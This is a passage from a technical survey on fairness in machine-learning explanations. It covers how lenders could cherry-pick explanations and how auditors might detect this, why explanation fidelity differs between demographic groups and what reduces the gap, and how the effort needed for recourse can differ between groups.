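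Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a set of candidates and a criterion for ranking them. The candidates are all the explanations that the company's models and methods can produce for the applicant. The criterion might be the number of features changed or the size of the changes. An explanation $e$ for applicant $x$ is cherry-picked if

$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

that is, if some other candidate ranks above it. The definition assumes that the criterion is sound and that the company fixed it beforehand. A lender that openly adopted the rule "never mention gender" could follow it without cherry-picking in this sense. The more likely trick is to look at the candidates first and then announce whichever respectable criterion puts the preferred one on top.

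How much an auditor can detect depends on access. With the code, the random seeds and the stated criterion, the auditor can rerun the procedure and check whether each explanation ranks first by that criterion. The researchers simulated this on the Adult dataset with a random forest and a program that generates counterfactuals partly at random. The simulated company avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or relationship status. When it claimed to choose the explanation with the smallest overall change, the rerun exposed the false claim, because some of the chosen explanations had larger changes than others available.

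When the company instead claimed to change as few features as possible, the first ten cases showed nothing wrong. Many explanations tied for the fewest changes, so the company could usually offer one that left out the sensitive features. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed the selection. If 8 percent of all cases reveal it, an auditor who draws ten at random has a 43 percent chance of finding none, and needs about 36 cases to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

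An auditor with partial access lacks something such as the seeds or the model. The team paired 100 runs in which the generator could change any feature with 100 in which it could not change sensitive ones, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. This can happen because the generator stops at the first explanation that works, and leaving out some features can lead it to a shorter one. An auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to have lower quality would therefore miss many of them. Changing the seed often affected quality more than the restriction did.

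The paper shows that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if there are no limits on the possible models, methods and criteria. The auditor can sometimes prove that something is wrong if the company says it uses a simple model. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear scoring formula that adds up separate points for income and gender, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. No such formula could produce that pattern, so something in the lender's account must be false.

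Even with full access, a successful rerun confirms only that the stated procedure can produce the explanation. The company may have tried other seeds and methods and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more faith in rules set in advance, such as prescribed seeds and common standards for each industry, than in detection afterwards.

### Proving how an explanation was computed

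Cryptography can enforce some of these rules without making the model public. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender first publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The applicant's software can use the proof to check that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

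The system also stops the lender from trying random seeds until it gets an explanation it likes. LIME's altered copies depend on two random numbers, one that the lender commits to in advance and one that the applicant supplies, so neither side controls the result. Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. These figures are for neural networks with two layers of 16 units and explanations based on 300 altered copies. Larger models would take longer because the proof has to cover the model's prediction on every copy.

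An explanation can be inaccurate even when its proof is valid. LIME can hide the gap in a model with two thresholds, as described earlier, even when the lender runs it correctly. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender could commit to a model trained to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling this out would require a further proof of how the lender trained the model.

Auditors who can query the model can avoid some of these problems by measuring its treatment of groups directly. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a study of audits of language models, trained a surrogate to imitate a hate-speech classifier. The disparity between groups estimated from the surrogate matched the classifier's only after about 500 to 750 queries, so the researchers did not rely on the surrogate to guide their audit. Direct measurement also requires suitable data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*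 (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can make an unfair model pass its own audit by selecting the records used, and that a supervisory authority needs the full dataset to check whether the selection is representative.

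## Why explanation quality differs between groups, and what reduces the difference

A fidelity gap arises when a surrogate matches the model better for some kinds of people than for others, and those kinds of people are more common in one group. Suppose a lender's surrogate agrees with the model on 98 percent of employees but only 70 percent of the self-employed. If 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women are self-employed, fidelity is 89.6 percent for men and 95.2 percent for women, even though neither the model nor the surrogate uses sex. In general, if $q(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate agrees with the model about a person with data $x$, then

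$$F_m - F_w = \sum_x q(x)\,\big[P(x \mid m) - P(x \mid w)\big]$$

The gap is zero if $q$ is the same for everyone, or if men and women have the same mix of data. Popoola and Sheppard trace poor explanations for a group either to bias in the model or to the explainer's assumptions. Both affect $q$, but the gap depends just as much on each group's mix of data.

### Surrogates that are too simple

A straight line cannot follow a curved boundary, so a linear surrogate will be wrong most often about people whose data lie near the bends. Balagopalan and colleagues found that LIME's gaps in AUROC tended to be smaller when the black box was a logistic regression. They suggest that LIME's linear surrogates fit such a model better than they fit a neural network.

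The gap can still be large when the black box is simple. On the MIMIC hospital data, explaining a logistic regression with a decision tree gave an AUROC gap of 8.1 points between the sexes, while explaining it with an additive model gave a gap of 0.4. A tree can only approximate a smooth slope in steps, so it fits a logistic regression badly even though both are simple. This comparison is good evidence that the surrogate itself can cause a gap, because the black box and the patients were the same.

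Limiting the number of features has a similar effect. Suppose a lender's model gives some weight to career breaks, which are common among women and rare among men. If an explanation limited to three features left out career breaks, it would describe most decisions about men well but many about women badly. This may be why the gaps for LIME and SHAP tended to be larger in shorter explanations, although the gaps for the global surrogates showed no steady pattern.

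LIME's gaps between groups also depend on how widely it spreads its altered copies around the original. The gaps were small when the copies lay very close to the original or very far from it. When the copies are very far away, LIME gives most of them almost no weight, so the surrogate matches the model at the applicant's own data point and fidelity approaches 100 percent for everyone. A developer could close the gap this way without giving applicants a better idea of what would happen if their income changed.

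### Group size

Unequal group sizes in the black box's training data do not account for most of the gaps between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by repeating records from smaller groups until every group was equally common in that data. For the neural networks, the gap in matching predictions fell in five of the 12 combinations of dataset and explainer (LIME, the additive model and the tree) and rose in seven. On the law-school data, LIME's gap fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points, but the tree's rose from 7.4 to 9.1. Many of the other changes were small compared with the variation between runs. These results fit the earlier finding that the majority was often the worst-served group.

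### Group information in other features

The models in this audit did not receive the protected attribute, but on all four datasets Balagopalan and colleagues could predict group membership from the remaining features clearly better than chance. If the features contained no information about the group, the bracket in the formula above would be zero for every $x$ and no surrogate could have a fidelity gap.

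To test this, they kept only features with zero estimated mutual information with the protected attribute, meaning that knowing the feature did not help predict the group. On MIMIC this left ten of 49 features, which barely predicted sex (an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). The gaps in matching predictions for the two global surrogates fell from between 0.9 and 2.2 points with all the features to between 0 and 0.6 points. But the tree used to explain the logistic regression still had an AUROC gap of 6.6 points.

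The result supports the idea that group information contributes to the gaps, but a model with ten features is probably also easier to imitate than one with 49. The reduced models predicted death for only about 3 percent of patients, so a surrogate that predicted survival for everyone would have matched them on about 97 percent. Balagopalan and colleagues partly answered this concern by training the model on data that repeated the records of patients who died, and they found similar reductions in the gaps. The test failed on the law-school data because, with so few features left, every model predicted the same outcome for all students.

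### Unfairness in the model

A model's unfairness can cause a fidelity gap when the surrogate is crude. Suppose a model predicts high income for 25 percent of men and 9 percent of women. A surrogate that predicts low income for everyone agrees with the model on 75 percent of men and 91 percent of women, so its fidelity gap is 16 points, the same as the model's parity gap. These percentages are close to those of the neural network on Adult, as estimated from its published parity gap and overall share of positive predictions. Real surrogates are better, but any surrogate that predicts the more common answer too often will tend to have higher fidelity for the group that receives that answer more often.

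Balagopalan and colleagues observed that fidelity gaps were largest on Adult and the law-school data, where they considered the models least fair. Some of their own figures don't fit this pattern. The models that predicted reoffending had parity gaps of about 22 points, larger than those on Adult, but their fidelity gaps never exceeded 2.4 points. On the law-school data, the parity gap was 26 points for the logistic regression and 14 for the neural network, yet all three explainers had larger fidelity gaps for the neural network.

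The researchers also used adversarial debiasing to make two neural networks fairer, then measured the gaps again. In this method, a second model learns to guess each person's group from the black box's predictions, and training penalises the black box when the guesses are correct. The table shows the law-school results in percentage points. The first column of results gives the baseline that Balagopalan and colleagues used, an original model trained on data in which passes and failures were equally common. They did not balance the data for the debiased model, so the second column is a better baseline.

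| Surrogate and measure | Original, balanced outcomes | Original, unbalanced outcomes | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, matching predictions | 7.4 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Tree, AUROC | 5.8 | 21.7 | 7.0 |
| Additive model, matching predictions | 7.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Additive model, AUROC | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

The well-known drop from 7.4 to 0.8 points thus results from two changes, and debiasing probably accounts for less than half of it. The tree still ranked students much less faithfully for some racial groups than for others.

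Debiasing made the predictions worse in this case. The debiased model's AUROC in predicting who would pass was only 62 percent, compared with 83 percent for the original model with balanced outcomes, and it still had a parity gap of 9 points. When the team pushed the parity gap down to about 1 point, the model predicted a pass for more than 99 percent of students. Almost any surrogate can imitate such a model equally well for every group, because its predictions barely vary. On MIMIC, debiasing did not make the predictions worse, but there was less bias to correct. The parity gap fell from 2.0 to 0.6 points, and the tree's gap in matching predictions fell from 2.0 to 1.6, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

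### Simulations with known causes

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. For *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) instead generated 20,000 artificial records from rules they wrote. Each record has a protected attribute $A$, two features $L$ and $C$, and an outcome $Y$. In a loan example, these could be sex, income, work experience and repayment. Sex affects income, experience affects both income and repayment, and income affects repayment. In the basic version, two applicants with the same income and experience are equally likely to repay, whatever their sex.

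The team trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without the protected attribute as an input, and explained them with LIME. They then varied four conditions:

- **Sample size.** The disadvantaged group made up between 50 and 5 percent of the training data.
- **Covariate shift.** The training data did not represent the people the model would later assess. The team deleted records of disadvantaged people with low values of $L$, as if a bank's old files contained no women on low incomes although such women now apply.
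- **Concept shift.** The same value of $L$ implied different outcomes in the two groups, as if a given income predicted repayment differently for men and women.
- **Omitted variable.** The model did not receive $C$, even though $C$ affects the outcome directly.

The table gives the difference in fidelity between the groups, in percentage points, at the most severe setting of the first three conditions.

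| Condition | Network with $A$ | Network without $A$ | Logistic regression with $A$ | Logistic regression without $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size (5% of the data) | at most 1.6 | 0.2 | at most 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Covariate shift (20% overlap) | 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Concept shift (high) | 5.9 | 27.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Sample size had little effect. For models without the protected attribute, the gap was about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up half of the records or a twentieth. Leaving out $C$ also had little effect, although the neural network's gap rose from 0.3 to 1.6 points as the direct effect of $C$ grew.

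Covariate shift mattered mainly for models that used the protected attribute. One likely reason is that a model that doesn't use sex applies one rule to both groups, so records of men on low incomes also determine its predictions for women on low incomes. A model that uses sex can learn a separate rule for women, which is unconstrained at incomes that no woman in the training data had.

By far the largest gap, 27.63 points, occurred under high concept shift for a neural network without the protected attribute. The rule for the outcome shows how extreme this setting is. The outcome has a 90 percent probability if the following score is zero or more, and a 10 percent probability otherwise:

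$$i = 0.5C - L + 1.5AL + \beta(1-A)L - 0.2$$

In the advantaged group ($A = 1$), each unit of $L$ adds 0.5 to the score. In the disadvantaged group ($A = 0$), it adds $\beta - 1$. The "low" setting, $\beta = 1.5$, also gives 0.5, so there is no concept shift. The "moderate" setting gives −0.5 and the "high" setting −1.5. In the loan example, the high setting would mean that a higher income makes men more likely to repay and women much less likely to. The network's gap was 3.7 points at the moderate setting, where the effect of $L$ is already completely reversed between the groups.

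Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that leaving out the attribute hides its importance in the model's predictions. The simulation's rules point to a more specific mechanism. For a given $C$, the groups differ in $L$ by 0.7, which is large relative to the random variation in $L$. A neural network can therefore largely infer a person's group from $L$ and $C$ and apply a different rule to each group. The resulting boundary probably bends too much for LIME's linear approximations to fit well. A logistic regression cannot learn such a boundary, so LIME can easily approximate the model. The tiny gaps for logistic regression show only that a linear explainer can describe a linear model, even one that is wrong about many people.

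### The same causes in the Adult data

Mhasawade and colleagues then looked for these effects in Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, weekly working hours as $L$ and nationality as an omitted variable. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models were about 13 points less accurate for them. In their abstract, they call the findings on concept shift and omitted variables consistent with the simulations, but several results are in the opposite direction.

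Leaving sex out of the neural network reduced the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, whereas leaving out the attribute greatly increased it in the simulated concept shift. Leaving out nationality reduced the gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas leaving out $C$ increased it in the simulation. To create covariate shift, the team removed men who worked long hours from the training data. As they put these men back, the gap rose from 0.5 to 2.9 points for the network that used sex, instead of falling. It did fall for the models without sex, from 4.6 to 2.9 points for the network and from 2.1 to 0.4 for the logistic regression. Sample size mattered more for the logistic regressions than it had in the simulations. As the share of men rose from 5 to 50 percent, their gaps fell from 3.8 to 1.4 points without sex and from 2.1 to 1.1 with it.

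The simulations therefore show that these conditions can cause fidelity gaps, but not that they cause the gaps in Adult. Nobody knows the true causal structure of census data, and the researchers could not vary its concept shift. Their gaps for LIME and a neural network trained without sex as an input are also far smaller than the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues found on the same dataset. The two teams used different networks, training data and LIME settings, so a gap measured by one team may not carry over to another developer's system.

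Mhasawade and colleagues recommend first working out the causal structure, then including the protected attribute if it affects the outcome directly, not only through other features. Lenders may not be allowed to follow this advice. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that the law excludes protected attributes from predictive models in high-risk areas such as credit scoring, education and employment.

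### Retraining and rebalancing the explainer

A developer who can't change the data or the model can still change how the explainer learns. Balagopalan and colleagues adapted Just Train Twice to LIME. The adapted method first fits LIME's linear surrogate as usual and identifies the altered copies for which the surrogate's yes-or-no prediction differs from the model's. It then multiplies the weights of those copies by a fixed factor and fits the surrogate again. This suits LIME because the copies are artificial people who belong to no group, and the refitting doesn't need group labels. The developer still needs group labels to choose the factor, which the team set to maximize fidelity for the worst-served group.

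Retraining reduced LIME's AUROC gap on Adult, the law-school data and MIMIC, but not on the reoffending data, when the black boxes were neural networks. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. AUROC also understates LIME's problem on Adult before retraining, because the gap in how often its predictions matched the black box's was far larger. There was little to improve when the black boxes were logistic regressions.

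For the decision trees, the team repeated records from smaller groups in the explainer's training data until all groups were equally common. This mostly did not help. On MIMIC, it looked promising for the neural network but substantially increased the gap for the logistic regression. MIMIC's published gaps imply that the larger sex makes up only about 55 percent of patients, so balancing the sexes changes the data very little. The large change in the gap may therefore reflect how unstable small trees are.

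In the earlier example of a model with two thresholds, balancing the groups would move the surrogate's single threshold from 5.1 towards 5.5. That would close the fidelity gap but leave the model's parity gap hidden. A tree that could split people by group would solve both problems, so a richer surrogate is a better remedy here than balancing the data.

### Remedies for explanations in words

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested remedies for explanations written by language models. They had five models turn SHAP results into short narratives for people who had received an unfavourable decision. Certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups, which is the mechanism behind the formula at the start of this section. Using a more faithful language model removed the gaps in faithfulness. The narratives still differed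 between groups in tone and in how much of the decision they explained, mainly because the model was told the person's protected attributes. Withholding those attributes mostly removed these differences, so a developer would need both remedies.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two changes to the instructions given to language models that justify decisions. On one measure, the changes reduced the disparity between groups by 78 to 95 percent in both models tested. Six of the 32 comparisons gave significant results, four of them on that measure and two on the other seven measures. According to the paper, the large reduction could mean either that the explanations came to reflect the decision more consistently across groups or that they became equally generic for everyone.

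### Levelling down and the worst-served group

Making every explanation generic would be a case of levelling down, where groups become equal because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Balagopalan and colleagues point to research on predictive models in which the pursuit of equal performance tended to make all groups worse off, and they expect a similar trade-off between the fidelity gap and overall fidelity. They suggest that it may then be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group:

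$$\max_E \; \min_j \; F_j(E)$$

Suppose a lender can choose between three surrogates.

| Surrogate | Fidelity, men | Fidelity, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| C | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

A lender that minimises the gap will choose B, although A would give both men and women more accurate explanations. A lender that maximises the worst group's fidelity will choose C, which gives women their highest fidelity, though it is still 4 points lower than men's.

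This rule also has drawbacks. It would select a surrogate with 86 percent fidelity for both groups over surrogate A, which lowers fidelity for men by 9 points to raise it for women by one. A developer could prevent this by also setting a minimum for overall fidelity. The rule also depends on correctly identifying the worst-served group, which is hard when some groups have few members in the test data. Because the rule considers only how often the surrogate agrees with the model, the surrogate it selects may not show the model's parity gap.

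There is little evidence yet on how often equal explanations require levelling down. Balagopalan and colleagues used worst-group fidelity to tune both the retrained LIME and the rebalanced trees, and neither method significantly changed overall fidelity.

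## What it shows when explanations differ between groups

Making explanations equal across groups helps only if the difference is a fault. Suppose a lender's model uses only income to assess employees, but also uses years in business, tax debts and cash reserves to assess the self-employed. If more men than women are self-employed, accurate explanations will be longer for men on average. The same difference would appear if the model used all four features for everyone and the explainer left out three of them for most women. Someone who sees only the explanations cannot tell which has happened.

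### Separating the model's behaviour from the explainer's errors

The most direct test is to check fidelity within each group. An auditor can use the prediction gap from *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, making small random changes only to the features each explanation leaves out. If the model's output moves a lot for women and little for men, the explainer has omitted something that matters for women. If it barely moves for either, the shorter lists are probably complete. Small changes can still miss a feature that matters only past a distant threshold, such as a career break of more than two years.

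The auditor can also run several explainers on the same model. If only one shows a difference between groups, the model alone cannot account for it. If they all show it, that suggests the model is the cause but doesn't prove it, because explainers can share a flaw. For example, LIME and many versions of SHAP test the model on unrealistic combinations of features.

It is easier to tell why explanations differ between groups when the model's workings are known. A logistic regression, for example, gives each feature the same weight for everyone, so it cannot rely on more features for men than for women. If its explanations are longer for one group, the difference must come from the explainer or from the people's own data.

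### Reading a difference in sparsity

Dai and colleagues do not consider unequal sparsity a problem in itself, because the model may use more features for one group. They warn that forcing explanations to be the same length could greatly reduce their fidelity. If the lender cut every list to one feature, a self-employed man refused because of tax debts might be told only about his income.

Their results include the test with a known model, a logistic regression. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave significantly different list lengths for the two groups on all three datasets (p-values of 0.016 or less), and LIME did so on one. The plain gradient method, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and MAPLE (another local surrogate) showed no significant difference on any dataset. Because a logistic regression uses the same features for everyone, the differences cannot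 mean that the models used more features for one group.

The likely cause is the difference noted earlier between a feature's weight in the model and its contribution for one person. Gradients follow the weights, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on how far a person's values are from a reference point. Suppose income and two other features each add one point to a score for every unit above average. If a man is one unit above average on all three, his explanation lists all three. If a woman is above average on income and average on the other two, her explanation lists only income. Both explanations are right, and the model applied the same rule to both people.

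The paper's definition also counts only features with a weight above 0.01, so it leaves out features that lower the score. One group's lists may therefore be longer simply because more of its members' features raise the score.

For the neural network trained on German credit data, the three gradient-based explainers all showed a sparsity gap, while LIME, SHAP and MAPLE did not. The model could be using more features for one sex, but because the results differ by type of explainer, only a fidelity check within each group could show whether it is.

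### Explanation quality as evidence of a biased model

In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) treat a gap in explanation quality as a sign that the model itself is biased. They argue that a model can satisfy demographic parity and still reach its decisions through an unfair procedure that outcome-based measures would not detect.

They score each explanation by removing the feature it ranks highest and checking whether the model's answer changes from right to wrong. The explanations with the highest $K$ percent of scores count as high quality. Their first metric compares how often the two groups, $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, receive one:

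$$\Delta_{\text{REF}} = \big|P(\hat{q}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{q}=1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

where $\hat{q}=1$ marks a high-quality explanation. If 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women receive one, the gap is 20 points. The second metric, $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$, is the difference between the groups' average scores among these top explanations.

Concluding from such a gap that the model is biased means assuming that the explainer works equally well for both groups, which is what Dai and colleagues set out to test. Zhao and colleagues used only one explainer, GraphLIME, so they could not separate its errors from the model's behaviour.

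Their score can also differ between groups when the explainer and the model treat everyone alike. Suppose a model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings. The approved men have both, while the approved women have only one, and all of them would repay. Removing the explanation's top feature changes the decision for every approved woman but no approved man, so the women's explanations all count as good and the men's as bad, although each names a feature that supported approval.

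The score does reflect something about the model's behaviour, because it comes from running the model on altered data. Zhao and colleagues also point out that comparing the content of explanations requires an expert to judge which differences are legitimate, whereas a quality score can be used in any field. They present their metrics as a complement to the usual ones and allow for other measures of quality. A gap between groups is therefore a reasonable prompt for further checks, but not proof of bias.

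They also used the idea to train fairer models. A neural network first converts each person's data into an internal list of numbers, called a representation, from which it makes its prediction. Their method adds a penalty when the representations of the two groups are far apart, both for the original data and after removing each person's most important feature:

$$L = L_u + \lambda\big[D(H_0, H_1) + D(H_0^m, H_1^m)\big]$$

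Here $L_u$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $D$ is a distance, $H_0$ and $H_1$ are the groups' representations, $m$ marks the versions with a feature removed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares an ordinary neural network with one trained this way and shows all gaps multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Parity gap | $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
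| Recidivism | 6.1 → 1.2 | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
| German credit | 39.8 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| School grades, Portuguese | 2.1 → 1.0 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| School grades, maths | 2.1 → 4.6 | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

The method reduced the parity gap on three of the four datasets, but $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ rose on three. On the German credit data, both explanation gaps grew while the parity gap fell by more than 30 points. Many of the changes in the explanation gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to choosing each model's settings by a combined score that also rewards accuracy. The training was meant to close the explanation gaps, but it improved the fairness of the predictions more.

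### Features that matter more for some subgroups

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, compare the content of explanations instead of their quality. Their motivation is an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which schools steer bright students in the majority towards finance and those in a minority towards maths. Studying finance is then a good predictor of brightness only in the majority, so a model that picks finance students will find most of the bright students but overlook those in the minority.

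For a feature $f$ and a subgroup $g$ of $|g|$ people out of $n$, they measure the difference between the feature's average importance in the subgroup and in the whole dataset:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x \in g} F(f,x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} F(f,x)\right|$$

where $F(f,x)$ is the importance that an explainer such as SHAP gives the feature for person $x$. Subgroups can combine race, sex, age and other protected attributes, so there are too many to check one by one. The search algorithm instead repeatedly solves a classification problem, choosing whom to include so that the disparity is as large as possible while the subgroup stays within a set size.

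In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences had a much higher SHAP importance for a subgroup of about 9 percent of defendants, defined largely by being a Native American or African American man. The model was only about 1 percent less accurate for them. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7 percent and lowered the false-positive rate by 7.5 percent. This improvement is better evidence than the SHAP values alone because it does not depend on SHAP being right. But a subgroup of that size would have only about 110 people in the test data, so a gain of 7 percentage points would mean correct predictions for about eight more people.

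A disparity in SHAP values, like a disparity in explanation length, may reflect differences in people's data rather than the model's rule, for example if one subgroup is richer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the disparity can arise partly because a feature is correlated with the protected attributes.

In the same study, subgroups with large disparities also tended to differ on standard fairness metrics, but for SHAP part of this link is arithmetic. In one COMPAS subgroup, age had an average contribution of 0.41, compared with 0.01 overall, and the model predicted reoffending 37 percentage points more often. An increase of 0.40 in one feature's average SHAP contribution raises the average output by the same amount unless other features offset it.

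Some of the most striking figures come from small numbers. On US census data, LIME's importance score for age was 225 times as high for one subgroup as for the population, mainly because the population average was close to zero. In the student dataset, which has 395 records, the subgroup that the search found with LIME was 1 percent of the data, or about four students.

The choice of explainer also affected which subgroup showed the largest disparity. When the task was to predict reoffending, the largest disparity involved age with both LIME and SHAP, but in different subgroups and with opposite signs. These results do not necessarily conflict, because each search reports only its largest disparity. Computing both explainers' values for both subgroups would show whether they disagree.

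Chang and colleagues describe their method as a way to find places to investigate, not as "definitive proof of bias". On artificial data, it found a disparity they had planted and raised no false alarm when the data contained no disparity. That is evidence that the search algorithm works, but an analyst still has to find out whether a disparity in real data comes from the explainer, the model or how the data were collected.

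### When one group has to change more

The ambiguity matters in practice when an explanation tells people how to get a better decision. Researchers call the ability to reverse a decision "recourse." If a lender tells rejected women to raise their incomes by more than it tells rejected men to, the model may require a larger increase from women, or the program that generates the advice may have missed an easier way for them to get approved.

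Let $r(x)$ be the smallest change that would get applicant $x$ approved, $c(x)$ the change the lender advises, and $s(x) = c(x) - r(x)$ the unnecessary part. With bars for group averages,

$$\bar{c}_w - \bar{c}_m = (\bar{r}_w - \bar{r}_m) + (\bar{s}_w - \bar{s}_m)$$

| Average rise in income | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rise needed | €4,000 | €6,000 | €2,000 |
| Unnecessary part | €1,000 | €5,000 | €4,000 |
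| Rise advised | €5,000 | €11,000 | €6,000 |

In this example, two thirds of the difference comes from the search. An auditor can show this by resubmitting a woman's file with a smaller rise in income and getting an approval. Failing to find a smaller change proves less, because one may still exist. A formula for the smallest change exists only for simple models, such as linear ones.

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compares three search methods on the same models, using four credit datasets and the Adult dataset. The simplest method copies the most similar applicant whom the model approves. The second starts from such an applicant and swaps features one at a time to keep the number of changes small. The third, an evolutionary search, creates new candidate files and keeps improving them.

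The evolutionary search left the disadvantaged group with almost no extra burden on any dataset, measured by either the size or the number of changes. Copying an approved applicant left the group with the largest extra burden. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that copying does badly where there are few approved applicants to copy, as is often the case for disadvantaged groups. These results are good evidence that the search method can cause much of the difference between groups, although their measure counts any difference in the disadvantaged group's favour as zero.

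They also conclude that the type of model does not systematically affect the gap, but their data support this less well. The test for the size of the changes used only five datasets and gave a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### One rule, unequal effort

Even when the advice requires the least possible effort, a gap between groups does not mean that the model applies a different rule to each. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two groups have the same average income, but incomes vary twice as much in one group. A model that approves everyone above the average makes no mistakes and approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity.

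Rejected people in the two groups nevertheless fall short by different amounts. For normally distributed incomes with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average shortfall is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is €10,000 in one group and €20,000 in the other, rejected applicants need on average about €8,000 more income in the first group and €16,000 more in the second. Accurate advice has to show this difference. Two groups can also need the same average change even though the model rejects far more people in one of them.

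Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider the unequal effort unfair because people in one group have to work harder for the same result. But changing the model in this example would make its predictions worse, so they suggest that subsidies or tax breaks for the disadvantaged group may sometimes be the better remedy.

### Changing the model or changing the advice

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, change the model by penalizing differences in recourse between groups during training. They measure recourse as the distance between a rejected person and the model's decision boundary, and the penalty is the difference between the groups' average distances. With support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent. For curved boundaries, the gap between groups shrank by 51 to 100 percent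 on the training data but only 23 to 55 percent on new people.

For black-box models, the method uses LIME to estimate each rejected person's distance from the decision boundary. It then retrains the model with less weight on rejected people who are far from the boundary, which moves the boundary towards them. The measured gap between groups fell by between 14 and 100 percent on new data. But the gap was also measured with LIME, so if LIME approximates the model less accurately for women, part of the gap and part of the improvement may be LIME's error.

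In *Explain it in the Same Way!*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) change the advice rather than the model. Their method draws a cost at random from those faced by the disadvantaged group and penalizes advice that costs less. On data about crime in US communities, with a decision tree as the model, this cut the difference in median cost between groups from 0.46 to 0.09. But the median cost rose for both groups, from 1.06 to 1.52 for the advantaged group and from 1.52 to 1.61 for the disadvantaged group. When the method searched freely for the closest change, median costs rose for both groups in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

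Gupta and colleagues had objected to this approach three years earlier. People can take an easier route if one exists, so hiding it from them does not make recourse more equal. In the example above, telling men to earn €11,000 more would close the gap without helping any woman. A better search could cut the women's figure to €6,000 and the men's to €4,000. Closing the remaining €2,000 gap would require changing the model or people's circumstances.

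Making the predictions fairer does not reliably close the gap either. Cavus and Yardimci tried reweighting, which gives under-represented combinations of group and outcome more influence in training. It often brought approval rates closer together, but the average gap in the size of the changes rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. They recommend another method, which duplicates or discards records near the decision boundary, because it improved both parity and some measures of recourse. On Adult, however, it overshot on equal opportunity. High-earning women had been about 0.92 times as likely as high-earning men to get the favourable prediction, and became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely.

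### Changes that have side effects

A rise in income usually increases savings too, but measures based on distance don't account for this. Suppose a lender adds income and savings, and a man and a woman are each €6,000 short. If income and savings are treated as separate, both applicants are advised to earn €6,000 more. But if every extra €1,000 of income also adds €500 to men's savings and only €200 to women's, because women have higher care costs, the man needs €4,000 more income and the woman €5,000. The distance is the same for both, so it doesn't reflect this €1,000 difference.

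Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore define the cost of recourse with a causal model that includes such effects. They also propose a stricter test for individuals, based on whether a person's cost would have been the same had they belonged to another group. In one simulation, the method of Gupta and colleagues cut the gap in distance from 0.65 to 0.25, but the gap in causal cost only from 0.27 to 0.21, and accuracy fell from 88 to 66 percent. Models that used only features unaffected by group membership passed the individual test but lost a similar amount of accuracy. Accuracy recovered when the models also used the part of each remaining feature that group membership does not explain, but in practice estimating that part requires untestable assumptions.

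They also tried the individual test on Adult. For one version of a young married man with US nationality, the easiest route to a high-income prediction was a professional degree, with a difficulty score of 6.2. For the version without US nationality, it was self-employment and a 92-hour working week, with a score of 64.2. The causal model also gave the second version less education, so the difference reflects both the classifier's rule and the assumed effects of nationality on his life. They had to estimate those effects from the data and search a limited grid of actions, so an easier route may have existed. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem by limiting its search for group explanations to changes people can make in the real world.

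## Explanations written by language models

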